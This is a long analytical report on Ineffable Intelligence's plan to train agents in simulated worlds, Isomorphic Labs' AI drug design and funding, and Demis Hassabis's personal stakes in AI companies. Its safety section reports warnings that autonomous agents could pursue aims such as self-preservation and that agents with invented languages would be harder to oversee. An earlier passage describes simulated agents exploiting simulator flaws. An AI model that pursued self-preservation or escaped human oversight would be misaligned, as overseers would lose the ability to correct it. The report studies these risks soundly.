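Real-world trials can also be slow. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million games had taken a day, as a simple laboratory test might, playing them one after another would have taken about 120,000 years. Trials also wear out robots and can harm patients.

Ineffable plans to train agents in simulated worlds. The fullest description of the plan is second-hand, from FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts. Its page *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026) summarises interviews with Silver and Lasse Espeholt, who leads computing and engineering at Ineffable. They plan to build "crucibles", large simulations with realistic physics, where millions of agents would interact. The agents would have simple objectives, and the founders hope that trade, communication and tool use would emerge. Ineffable's job advertisements ask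 for experience with distributed simulation, which is consistent with this account.

There is some precedent for learning without human data. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had simulated agents play hundreds of millions of rounds of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The seekers also learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor, which the designers had not intended and would not work in a real room. So rich behaviour can emerge from a simple goal, but some of it will depend on flaws in the simulator.

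Sutton's own work raises a related doubt. Javed and Sutton (2024), in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep learning while it acts. A simulator, which also runs on computers, leaves out nearly all of that complexity. The best defence of the crucibles is that they could teach an agent how to learn, and the agent could learn the facts about our world later. Nobody has shown that such skills transfer from a simulation to chemistry or medicine.

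### Competing with language models

Ineffable's rivals already use reinforcement learning. Laboratories reward their models for results a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Kahn's description of chatbot training omits this important part, mentioning only pre-training and feedback from human evaluators, often a thumbs up or down. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied training with computer-checked rewards to a pre-trained model without first showing it human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

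This is a serious problem for Ineffable, because its competitors can get much of the benefit of learning from experience while keeping the head start that human text provides. A pre-trained model already has concepts such as proof and molecule. Ineffable's agents would have to discover equivalent concepts, and somebody would then have to connect these to human words and measurements before they were useful.

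Silver could reply that pre-training gives a model a head start in one direction but makes it harder to go in another. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) provides evidence for this. It compared language models with and without reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The models with reinforcement learning did better on the first try, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

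But a system trained on human text can go beyond human knowledge, contrary to the strict version of the claim. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic test selects the best ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The case for Ineffable now depends on a weaker claim, that starting without human data will eventually lead further. That may be true, but the laboratories combining both methods have produced much more.

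Ineffable has published nothing that would help settle the matter. FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) found no paper, benchmark result or demonstration as of 14 November 2026, only an introductory note from January on the company's website. In an October interview on Sequoia's podcast, Silver predicted strong evidence within a year and said the company intends to share its science. FutureSearch's middle estimate for a first publication is November 2027, and it gives a 25% chance that no headline result will appear by the end of 2028. These are rough guesses, but a long wait would be normal for a company still building its simulators.

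### How the company started

Heather Gorham, a partner at the Seattle venture firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024, well before he left DeepMind, to learn about new forms of reinforcement learning. According to Kahn, she also wanted Flying Fish to have an early chance to invest if he ever started a company. The firm later made the first investment in Ineffable.

Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set up Ineffable in November 2025, while Silver was on sabbatical from DeepMind. Silver did not return. He became a director of Ineffable on 16 January 2026, and a month later the British company register no longer listed Rose as a "person with significant control", usually someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Rose left the board in July. A spokesperson told Kahn that Rose was a friend who had helped get the company running, and that Silver did not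 regard him as a cofounder.

The title went instead to six people who arrived later. Four came from Google DeepMind:

- Junhyuk Oh runs reinforcement learning. In 2025 he was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, so Ineffable may try to automate part of its own research.
- Wojciech Czarnecki leads the science team and previously studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete.
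- Lasse Espeholt helped build Google's MetNet weather models.
- Chris Apps managed large research projects and now leads "mission acceleration".

The other two are Alexandre Laterre and Gorham. Laterre, formerly head of research at the London AI company InstaDeep, oversees research engineering. Gorham works on computing, fundraising and operations.

Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, sees the hires as an attempt to rebuild one DeepMind team from before the laboratory reorganised around Gemini. That slightly overstates the case, since only Apps, Czarnecki and Oh worked on AlphaStar with Silver. But those three are a sensible choice for this project, because they have trained large numbers of agents in a complicated simulated world and know how much AlphaStar depended on human games.

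### The investors and the Google deal

Sequoia and Lightspeed led the April 2026 round, which Cooley calls Europe's largest seed financing. Sriramagiri and colleagues, whose own firm took part, give the fullest list of investors.

| Type of investor | Names |
|---|---|
| Investment firms | Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed, Index Ventures, DST Global, Bond Capital, EQT Ventures, Evantic Capital, Flying Fish Partners |
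| Technology companies | Google, Nvidia |
| British public investors | British Business Bank, Sovereign AI |
| Charitable foundation | Wellcome Trust |
| Individuals | "A group of thoughtful angels", without names |

Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on the deal, confirms that Google invested in Ineffable, but neither Ashurst nor EQT gives the amount. The Financial Times reported that Hassabis also holds a personal stake, though EQT's list does not show whether he was one of the angel investors. Besides providing money, the British government's fund says it is supporting Ineffable with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026).

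Google also became a major supplier. On 16 June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Ineffable had chosen it as "preferred cloud partner", which does not rule out other providers. Kahn mistakenly dates the announcement to July. Ineffable will use one of the largest clusters of A5X, a Google Cloud service built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The announcement does not give the price or the number of chips.

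Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing because the system has to create its data as well as learn from it. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to play its games and far fewer to train its network. Simulated worlds with millions of agents would need much more, so computing will probably take a large share of the $1.1 billion. Some of that money will go back to Google and Nvidia, which both own part of Ineffable and profit from what it spends on their products.

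FutureSearch reports that Ineffable was the first A5X customer and that the service became generally available only in November. Ineffable may have had access sooner, but its largest experiments have probably just begun. At the time of the deal, Stanciuc (2026) described the company as having "grand ambitions and no product" in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, and it still has no product.

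### Safety

Ineffable is trying to build an agent more capable than any human, but little is public about how it would keep such an agent under control. The company's description of itself in the Google Cloud announcement compares its goal to Darwin's discovery and does not mention safety. Lightspeed's article has a section on building the technology safely, but it relies on Silver's character and names no specific measures. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* gives a little more detail, saying that the firm "pushed hard on governance" before investing and was satisfied with Silver's answers, but it does not report those answers.

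The founders' most concrete commitment, which FutureSearch takes from their interviews, is to hold back from real-world use until the simulations provide enough evidence of safety. This order is sensible, because an agent trained only in a simulation would have learned nothing about people or computer networks and should therefore be easier to contain than a model trained on the internet. But the accounts of the plan don't explain what would count as enough evidence, whether outsiders could check it, or who could overrule Silver.

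Silver and Sutton discuss the risks more openly in their 2025 paper, accepting that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that a system that thinks less like a human may be harder to understand. Ineffable's method makes the second problem worse. Researchers can read the reasoning that language models write out in English, which is an imperfect guide, but they would lose even that with agents that had invented their own language.

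Silver and Sutton also suggest in the paper that the slowness of real experiments would naturally limit how fast an AI could improve itself. That reassurance fits Ineffable badly, because the company is building simulators largely to avoid that slowness.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would object to Ineffable's goal itself. They warn that AI agents with unchecked freedom to plan and act could pursue aims that conflict with human interests, such as self-preservation. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. Such a system might deliver many of the discoveries Ineffable promises. Silver would presumably answer that discovery requires experiments, and that something has to choose and run them. People could do that, and although progress would be slower, that seems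 acceptable until Ineffable publishes a way to control an agent that does it alone.

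## Isomorphic Labs and drug design by AI

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines, inside Alphabet in 2021, and he is still Isomorphic's chief executive. He was running DeepMind at the time, whereas the other founders left it to start their companies. Isomorphic grew out of AlphaFold 2, a system DeepMind had already built, so it had a firmer scientific basis than Ineffable, which still has to show that its method works on anything but games.

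A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could spend years working out a single shape in the laboratory. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape from the order of the amino acids alone, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. According to Isomorphic Labs, more than 3 million researchers have used the free database of AlphaFold's predictions. Drug companies care about these shapes because most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing how it behaves.

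### Who has funded Isomorphic, and who owns it

Thrive Capital, an American venture capital firm, led Isomorphic's first funding round, which raised $600 million in March 2025, and the $2.1 billion round that Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 12 May 2026. Alphabet and its venture capital arm GV invested again. The new investors were MGX from Abu Dhabi, Temasek from Singapore, the British government's Sovereign AI fund and CapitalG, another Alphabet fund. Hassabis called the round "a massive vote of confidence" from international investors, but three of the seven belonged to the Alphabet group. The company did not disclose a valuation, according to Rallies' *Isomorphic Labs’ $2.1B Series B Boosts AI Drug Pipeline Toward 2026 Trials*.

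On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion in funding. Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round, Andreessen Horowitz joined, and all the earlier investors took part again. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total for the three rounds at $7.7 billion. Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026) reports that the two 2026 rounds were the biotech industry's largest cash infusions of the year. If Isomorphic counts as an alumni company, the total for the eleven companies rises from $17.9 billion to about $22.9 billion.

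Isomorphic did not disclose the November valuation either. In October, Bloomberg's unnamed sources gave a range of $40 billion to $50 billion, according to *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). By early November they put it at about $50 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026). If that was the post-money figure, the new shares made up 10% of the company, and an existing shareholder who bought none of them kept nine-tenths of their old percentage. Alphabet bought some, so its percentage fell by less.

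Neither of the 2026 announcements gives the size of Alphabet's holding, and nobody can calculate it without valuations for the earlier rounds. Alphabet is probably still the largest shareholder, because it created the company and keeps investing, but it may or may not own more than half. The announcements don't mention any shares belonging to Hassabis either. He founded the company inside the group that employed him, so he may not own the large share that founders normally do.

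### From a protein to a medicine

Developing a drug typically takes more than ten years and over $2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Isomorphic has two main systems for speeding this up. AlphaFold 3, which it released with Google DeepMind in 2024, predicts the structure that forms when proteins bind to other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules in most pills. The Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, which the company described in February 2026, predicts these structures more accurately. It also estimates where on a protein a drug could attach and how tightly it would bind.

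Drug design starts with a target, usually a protein that helps cause a disease. A small-molecule drug must fit into a pocket in the protein's surface. Some pockets, called "cryptic" pockets, stay hidden until a drug is in place, so researchers may give up on a protein that a drug could reach. IsoDDE looks for pockets using only the protein's amino acid sequence. In one of the company's examples, it correctly predicted how a drug molecule sits in a cryptic pocket between two copies of the immune-system protein NKG2D, a case AlphaFold 3 got wrong.

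A pocket shows that a drug could reach the protein, but whether this would help a patient depends on how the disease works. AI has changed research on that question less. Isomorphic seems to agree, because it plans to build a network of partners to study disease biology.

The next step is to find a molecule that binds to the target. Drug companies traditionally use automated equipment to test a library of between 100,000 and a billion existing compounds, out of perhaps 10<sup>60</sup> possible small molecules, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication. The article reports that IsoDDE can search all 10<sup>60</sup> in days. No computer could check them one at a time, since even at a trillion a second this would take far longer than the age of the universe. IsoDDE instead generates batches of candidates and keeps improving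 them, a method that can find very good molecules but can't confirm that any of them is the best.

This kind of search depends on accurate predictions. Runs N' Poses, a test designed by outside researchers, measures how well a system places a small molecule in a protein when both are unlike anything in its training data. On the hardest cases, IsoDDE succeeded 50% of the time and AlphaFold 3 about 23%, according to the blogger Dubach. The gap was smaller for more familiar structures. Although IsoDDE still failed on half of the hardest cases, doubling the success rate there is a big advance because unfamiliar structures matter most for new kinds of drugs.

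IsoDDE also did well with antibodies, the large proteins that make up many newer medicines. On 334 difficult cases, it produced 2.3 times as many highly accurate structures as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, a free competitor. The second ratio is less impressive than it looks, because AlphaFold 3 must also have produced more than eight times as many as Boltz-2.

Isomorphic ran these comparisons itself and did not release extensive details of the system, as Endpoints News noted in an article republished by Patsnap Synapse. The company has a commercial reason for secrecy, since rivals had already built their own versions of AlphaFold 3, but the secrecy means outsiders have to take much of IsoDDE's performance on trust.

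A molecule can fit its target but bind too weakly to be useful. Chemists want potent drugs, which work in small amounts, and potency depends partly on binding affinity, or how strongly a molecule binds to its target. They normally make and test many variants, or run slow physics-based simulations. Dubach reports a correlation of 0.85 between IsoDDE's predicted affinities and the measured ones, compared with 0.78 for FEP+, a leading simulation method. A perfect correlation would be 1. Squaring these figures shows that IsoDDE accounted for about 72% of the variation in affinity and FEP+ for about 61%.

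The speed may matter more than the improvement in accuracy. Isomorphic says its predictions take a fraction of the time and money that the physics methods do, so a chemist could compare far more variants before making any.

Chemists also have to make the molecule safe, soluble and able to cross cell membranes, and improving one property often worsens another. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, argues that potency helps with safety because patients could take very potent molecules "at a much lower dose" and would have fewer side effects (quoted in AgentScout, 2026). This makes sense for side effects from a drug attaching to the wrong protein. A lower dose helps less when healthy tissue also needs the target protein, because the drug's intended effect is then harmful. The main results in the February announcement concern structures, pockets and affinity, so the public evidence on toxicity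 is weaker.

Laboratory and animal tests, known as preclinical work, come before trials in people. The first human trials mainly test safety and dose, and later ones test whether the drug works in larger groups of patients. AI design has changed human trials least. If a disease progresses over years, doctors may have to follow patients for years to see whether a drug slows it. *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Jaderberg, suggests that drug developers work with regulators on using AI predictions of toxicity in trials. Regulators would presumably want to see many such predictions come true before relaxing any requirements.

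### Isomorphic's case for the investment

Jaderberg told Sequoia that Isomorphic wanted a general engine for designing drugs and was not set on "a particular indication or a particular target". In the May announcement, he described the engine as "a repeatable way to design new medicines". A small biotech company often depends on one or two drugs and may collapse if they fail. Isomorphic could use the same engine on cancer, immune disorders and any other disease with a suitable target, so a single failure would harm it much less.

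Hassabis told Bloomberg that he wanted a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year" (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). American regulators approve around 50 new drugs in a typical year. Hassabis was presumably talking about designs, many of which would fail, but testing them would still take far more trials than any company now runs.

Vince Hankes, a partner at Thrive, told Fortune that nobody would want to fly in an aeroplane that people had designed by hand, "but all of our drugs are designed like that". The comparison works well for the steps IsoDDE handles, where a computer can reject bad designs before anyone spends money making them. It is less apt for the human body, because engineers can simulate the air around a wing much more accurately than anyone can simulate a patient, and they still need test flights.

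Isomorphic's leaders say the main scientific risk is behind them. Hassabis said in May that they had shown their approach to be "fundamentally sound", and Jaderberg later wrote, "Our hypothesis has been proven." He may be right if the hypothesis is that AI can design molecules that bind well in the laboratory, but investors also need those molecules to become medicines.

### Why a well-designed drug can fail

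About 10% of drugs that enter human trials reach patients, according to Fortune (2025). A drug can bind its target perfectly and still fail because the target does not drive the disease, or because an effective dose is also harmful.

Suppose designing a drug takes four years, testing it takes eight, and one in ten candidates succeeds. Cutting the design time to a few weeks would shorten the process from twelve years to about eight. The company would still have to put ten drugs through trials for every one it sold, and trials are expensive. If better design doubled the success rate to one in five, it would need to test only five. A lower failure rate would therefore be worth at least as much as faster design, but benchmarks of structure and affinity can't show whether Isomorphic has lowered its failure rate.

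Krishna Yeshwant, a managing partner at GV, answers part of this objection in the May announcement, where he predicts medicines "that will be better understood earlier in the process". A molecule that binds only to its target should cause fewer unexpected side effects, and researchers could reject more of the bad candidates before trials. That would reduce the failures caused by a poor molecule but do little about those caused by a poor target. The case for Isomorphic depends heavily on how many failures are of each kind.

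Other companies got AI-discovered drugs into human trials first. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) examines these drugs as an early test of the technology. As of November 2026, no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug. Chris Boshoff of Pfizer expects AI to spread quietly through drug development rather than transform it overnight, according to Newsroom America's summary of a December 2026 MIT Technology Review report. His forecast sounds more realistic than hundreds of drugs a year, at least for the next few years.

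### What the drug companies have paid

The large drug companies are better placed than most investors to judge Isomorphic, because they can test its molecules in their own laboratories. In 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis signed deals with the company worth nearly $3 billion in total. But Lilly paid only $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, together less than 3% of the total. They owe the rest only if the research reaches agreed milestones, so they risked fairly little money at the start.

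Later events are better evidence. Novartis expanded its deal in February 2025, about a year after signing it, and had presumably seen some of the results by then. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a partnership with Johnson & Johnson on 20 January 2026. Deutscher describes all three collaborations as focused on small molecules, but the Johnson & Johnson announcement also covers antibodies and other large molecules. On 19 November, two days after the $5 billion round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another partnership, with MSD, known as Merck in the United States.

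Four big drug companies now think the technology is worth trying, and at least one wanted more after using it. Their research budgets can easily absorb these upfront payments, so the deals show serious interest but not much confidence that the drugs will work in people.

### The first human trials

Isomorphic also has its own drug programmes in cancer and immunology, which it intends to take through early trials and then license to other companies. It has repeatedly changed its stated start date for those trials.

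| Date | Speaker | Expected start of human trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hassabis | By the end of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president | "The next big milestone", with no date |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | By the end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | Jaderberg | "Gearing up", with no date |
| 2 November 2026 | Jaderberg | Work still preclinical |
| 17 November 2026 | Hassabis | No new date, but more news in 2027 |

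Murdoch's remark appears in The Express Tribune's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs to launch human trials for AI-designed drugs*. AgentScout gives the year of Hassabis's first target as 2024, but AI Directory and *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*, a WIRED article from April 2026, give it as 2025. The later date is probably right. Isomorphic missed the target either way, and it will miss the second one unless a trial begins in the last weeks of December.

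Delays like this are common in drug development and don't show that anything is wrong with the molecules. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company's submissions to regulators were on track. But the delay does support the sceptics' doubts about speed. IsoDDE can reportedly design molecules in days, yet five years after Isomorphic was founded it had not announced a human trial, so most of the time must have gone on other things. Some of it went on building the engine, which the company won't have to do again from scratch, so its second and third drugs should be a fairer test of its speed than the first.

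Hassabis says more than 20 programmes are under way. If all of them reached human trials and each had an independent 10% chance of success, Isomorphic could expect two approved drugs and would have about an 88% chance of at least one. Both assumptions are optimistic, because some programmes will stop before they reach patients, and a flaw in the predictions of the engine they all rely on could make several fail at once.

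The November announcement includes the phrase "positive preclinical results" but gives no data, no name for the first drug to enter trials, and no date for the first dose. Even if a trial starts in 2027, it will mainly test safety, so it could be several years before anyone knows whether a drug designed by Isomorphic works.

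## Hassabis's personal investments and the question of conflict

Separately from his job at Isomorphic, Hassabis has put his own money into Anthropic, Inflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence and Entrepreneurs First, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic, Inflection and Ineffable all date from 2021 or later, so if the report is right, he bought those stakes while Google employed him to run an AI laboratory. That creates at least the possibility of a conflict of interest, in which private gain could sway a decision someone makes for an employer or the public, even if it never does.

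### The four stakes

| Organisation | Link to Hassabis | Earliest he could have invested | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei reportedly considers him a role model | 2021 | Shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 |
| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with him | 2022 | Suleyman left for Microsoft in 2024 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver worked with him for years at DeepMind | November 2025 | Raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 |
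| Entrepreneurs First | Matt Clifford, its co-founder, is a longtime associate | 2011 | Clifford took a job at Anthropic in September 2026 |

The amounts and exact dates of all four investments remain private. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment on the day the story appeared, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026). Neither Hassabis nor Google appears to have commented on the stakes since then.

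He may no longer hold all of the shares. The Financial Times wrote that he "was" an angel investor in Anthropic but "is" one in his former colleagues' businesses. The past tense more likely refers to when he invested, since the same article calls his holding a "stake", but it could mean that he had sold. MT Newswires changed the verb to "is" without new information. He may have recovered his money from Inflection, because Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of its staff and paid to license its models. Press reports at the time said investors would get their money back with a modest gain.

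Nothing public shows whether Google approved any of the investments. Someone at Google probably knew about at least one of them, because investors usually see a list of existing shareholders before they buy into a private company, and Google bought into both Anthropic and Ineffable. But the people who negotiate an investment do not usually rule on an executive's conflicts of interest, so their knowing about a stake would not mean that Google had approved it.

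### Anthropic's listing documents

Anthropic's stock market listing documents may not confirm the Hassabis stake, because they would not have to name an angel investor who kept a small holding. American rules mainly require a company to name its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. The company must also identify shareholders who sell in the offering, though it can group the smaller ones together. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the documents do give exact holdings for the seven co-founders, about 240 million shares each.

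Even large investors fall below that line. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors and that no venture capital firm owns more than 5%. A Reuters list of the company's key backers, which appears in KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, includes two wealthy individuals, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but not Hassabis. His absence is consistent with either a small stake or none.

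Schmidt's holding became public when unnamed people told Bloomberg that he owned about 1% of Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026). His stake was worth more than $10 billion and stayed out of public view until a month before the listing, so it isn't surprising that a smaller one also went unnoticed.

Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, chooses a majority of the board. Hassabis could not have steered Anthropic with an angel investor's shares, so any conflict would come from the money he stood to make.

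### What $100,000 invested in 2021 would be worth

Even a small early investment can become worth a very large sum. For example, an investor could have put $100,000 into Anthropic's Series A, the 2021 round that Tallinn led, though nothing connects that amount or that round to Hassabis.

The Straits Times, citing PitchBook, gives the 2021 valuation as $461 million. If that included the new money, $100,000 bought about 0.0217% of the company. The table shows how that stake was diluted in the four later rounds for which KSL gives both the sum raised and the valuation, and then in the public offering.

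| Sale of shares | Money raised | Valuation | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | $461 million | 0.0217% |
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 0.0205% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 0.0190% |
| Series G, early 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 0.0175% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 0.0163% |
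| Public offering, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | 0.0154% |

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that valuation, a 0.0154% stake would be worth about $232 million.

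The true figure must be lower, because the table leaves out several sources of dilution. Anthropic raised money in other rounds between 2021 and 2025, including $450 million in May 2023, and issued shares to its staff. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held around 1.8 billion share options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. If all this halved the stake again, the $100,000 would have become about $116 million.

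Halving is only a guess, but we can check it against Schmidt's holding. He invested "tens of millions" of dollars in the same round. If he invested $20 million, he bought about 4.3% of the company, and his 1% today is a little under a quarter of that. Applying the same dilution to the $100,000 stake gives about $75 million. If he invested $30 million, the figure is $50 million. So assuming a further halving probably understates the dilution, unless Schmidt has sold some of his shares. The Straits Times could not establish whether he has.

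There is also some doubt about the company's total value. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, but Cameron's figure of $1.27 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97.17 implies only about 13 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, and the employees' options and awards would explain a little over half of the gap. If the smaller count is right and Schmidt invested $30 million, the $100,000 would have become about $36 million.

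A reasonable range is therefore $40 million to $120 million, or 400 to 1,200 times the original investment. The Straits Times calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be more than 4,300 times the 2021 valuation, but an early investor's return is much smaller because later investors and employees now own so much of the company.

Hassabis might have done better or worse than this. KSL describes the Series A as Anthropic's first institutional financing, so an individual could have invested earlier and perhaps at a lower price. Anyone who invested a year or two later would have paid more.

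### How the stakes could have affected decisions at Google

A stake in Anthropic would have looked harmless in 2021, when Anthropic was a new research company without a product and DeepMind did long-term science at some distance from Google's main business. By the time Hassabis took charge of Google DeepMind in April 2023, Anthropic had released its first Claude model and Google had become one of its investors. If he kept his shares, the conflict grew without any action on his part, and he then spent more than three years running the laboratory that builds Gemini while owning part of a competitor.

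Google's ties to Anthropic complicated the question of conflict. KSL reports that Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and supplies it with cloud computing and AI chips. Google is therefore Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor, and its head of AI research would be an obvious person to consult about all three roles.

If Google pays $10 billion for new shares in Anthropic at a post-money valuation of $400 billion, it gets 2.5% of the company, but at $500 billion it gets only 2%. Google would therefore prefer the lower valuation, while existing shareholders would prefer the higher one. A Google executive might reasonably have asked Hassabis how good Anthropic's technology was, and an enthusiastic answer could have raised both the price Google paid and the value of his own shares.

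Supply contracts raise a similar problem. Google earns more if Anthropic pays high prices for chips and computing, but those prices reduce the returns to Anthropic's shareholders. Google's own researchers also need those chips, so a large order from Anthropic could leave fewer for training Gemini. Hassabis's job would have given him a strong reason to keep the chips, whatever his personal investments. There is no public evidence that he took part in any of these decisions, or that he favoured Anthropic if he did.

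The Ineffable stake may be harder to defend, even though the company is much smaller. Hassabis was already running Google DeepMind when he bought the shares, and Ineffable has since recruited several of his senior staff. When Ineffable makes a researcher an offer, Hassabis has to decide how hard to try to keep them and whether to enforce any restrictions in their contract. Losing a valuable researcher to Ineffable hurts Google but benefits Ineffable's shareholders, including Hassabis. He faced this conflict from the start with Ineffable, but not when Anthropic was founded.

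Anthropic also recruits from Google DeepMind and has hired John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis. The same conflict is weaker in Anthropic's case because the company has about 5,300 people, so one researcher makes less difference to it.

### The case that the stakes are harmless

Small early investments are common in technology, and people make them for many reasons. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times article in which Moskovitz said he and his wife invested "to promote safety". He now worries that Anthropic and AI are advancing too quickly for society to control. Hassabis has talked about AI safety for years, and he could easily have had a similar motive in 2021, when backing a group of safety researchers was not an obvious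 way to make a fortune.

A good motive does not remove a conflict of interest, though. Moskovitz is a poor precedent for Hassabis because he never ran Google's AI research. Schmidt is also a poor precedent, because he had left Google before Anthropic existed. He has backed Mistral and Reflection as well as Anthropic, so his investments overlap with DeepMind alumni's start-ups even more than Hassabis's do.

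The incentive may also have been small compared with the other things Hassabis cared about. If he had held a stake worth $75 million and could somehow have raised Anthropic's value by 1%, he would have gained $750,000. It is hard to believe that a Nobel laureate who had spent his career building DeepMind would damage it for that amount. The argument is weaker if his stake was ten or a hundred times larger, which is one reason it matters that the size of the stake is unknown.

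Google's interests often aligned with Hassabis's. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic were together worth about $316 billion after the listing. If Hassabis had helped Anthropic succeed, he would have enriched Google far more than himself. This is the best argument in his defence, and it applies to most of what happened to Anthropic after Google invested. It does not apply when Google was negotiating to buy more shares or sell computing to Anthropic, because the two companies wanted different prices. The argument is also weak for Ineffable, where the staff Google lost may have been worth more than its shares. Outsiders can't tell, because Google has not disclosed the size of that stake.

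Such investments also have a public benefit. Someone who understands frontier research can spot good ideas before ordinary investors do, and Ineffable's plan to build AI that learns without human data is unusual enough that a cautious investor might have turned it down. Entrepreneurs First helps people start companies before they have much to show. If laboratories banned their leaders from making such investments, some founders would lose their best-informed backers.

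This argument is stronger for Entrepreneurs First than for Ineffable. Ineffable attracted large investors so quickly that it probably did not need a personal cheque from Hassabis, though his name may have helped reassure others. Google could also have avoided the problem by supporting Silver with its own money, as it later did.

### What Google's rules would require

Google's published code of conduct has for years advised employees against personal investments in competitors or business partners when the investment might cause them, or appear to cause them, to harm Google. Under Alphabet's shorter code, which applies across the group, people should avoid conflicts of interest and situations that could reasonably look like one. Neither code bans such investments outright.

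One consideration in Google's code is how far the employee's role overlaps with the outside company's business. For Hassabis and Anthropic, the overlap was about as large as it could be after April 2023. Other considerations probably favour him, since he likely owns a tiny percentage of Anthropic and the voting structure gives him no control.

The code also mentions the size of an investment relative to the employee's wealth. A $100,000 investment might be trivial to someone who sold a company to Google, but a $75 million holding might not be, so the same shares could pass this test in 2021 and fail it in 2026. A sensible employer would therefore review a stake when the employee gets a bigger job, the outside company becomes a serious rival, or the stake's value rises sharply, all of which happened in Hassabis's case.

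Google could have reviewed Hassabis's stake in Anthropic and approved it without breaking its own rules. It could also have told him to sell the stake or to stay out of certain decisions. Like most companies, Google treats such rulings as private personnel matters, so the public cannot tell which of these happened, if any.

### Two British cases

Two well-known people in British AI policy also had to deal with an interest in Anthropic, and both cases are much better documented.

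Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was one of Anthropic's early backers. In 2023 the British government asked him to lead its new work on AI safety, which became the AI Safety Institute. He sold his Anthropic shares to take the role because he thought a public official who deals with AI companies should not have a financial interest in them. He estimates that the sale cost him at least $10 million, according to *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026).

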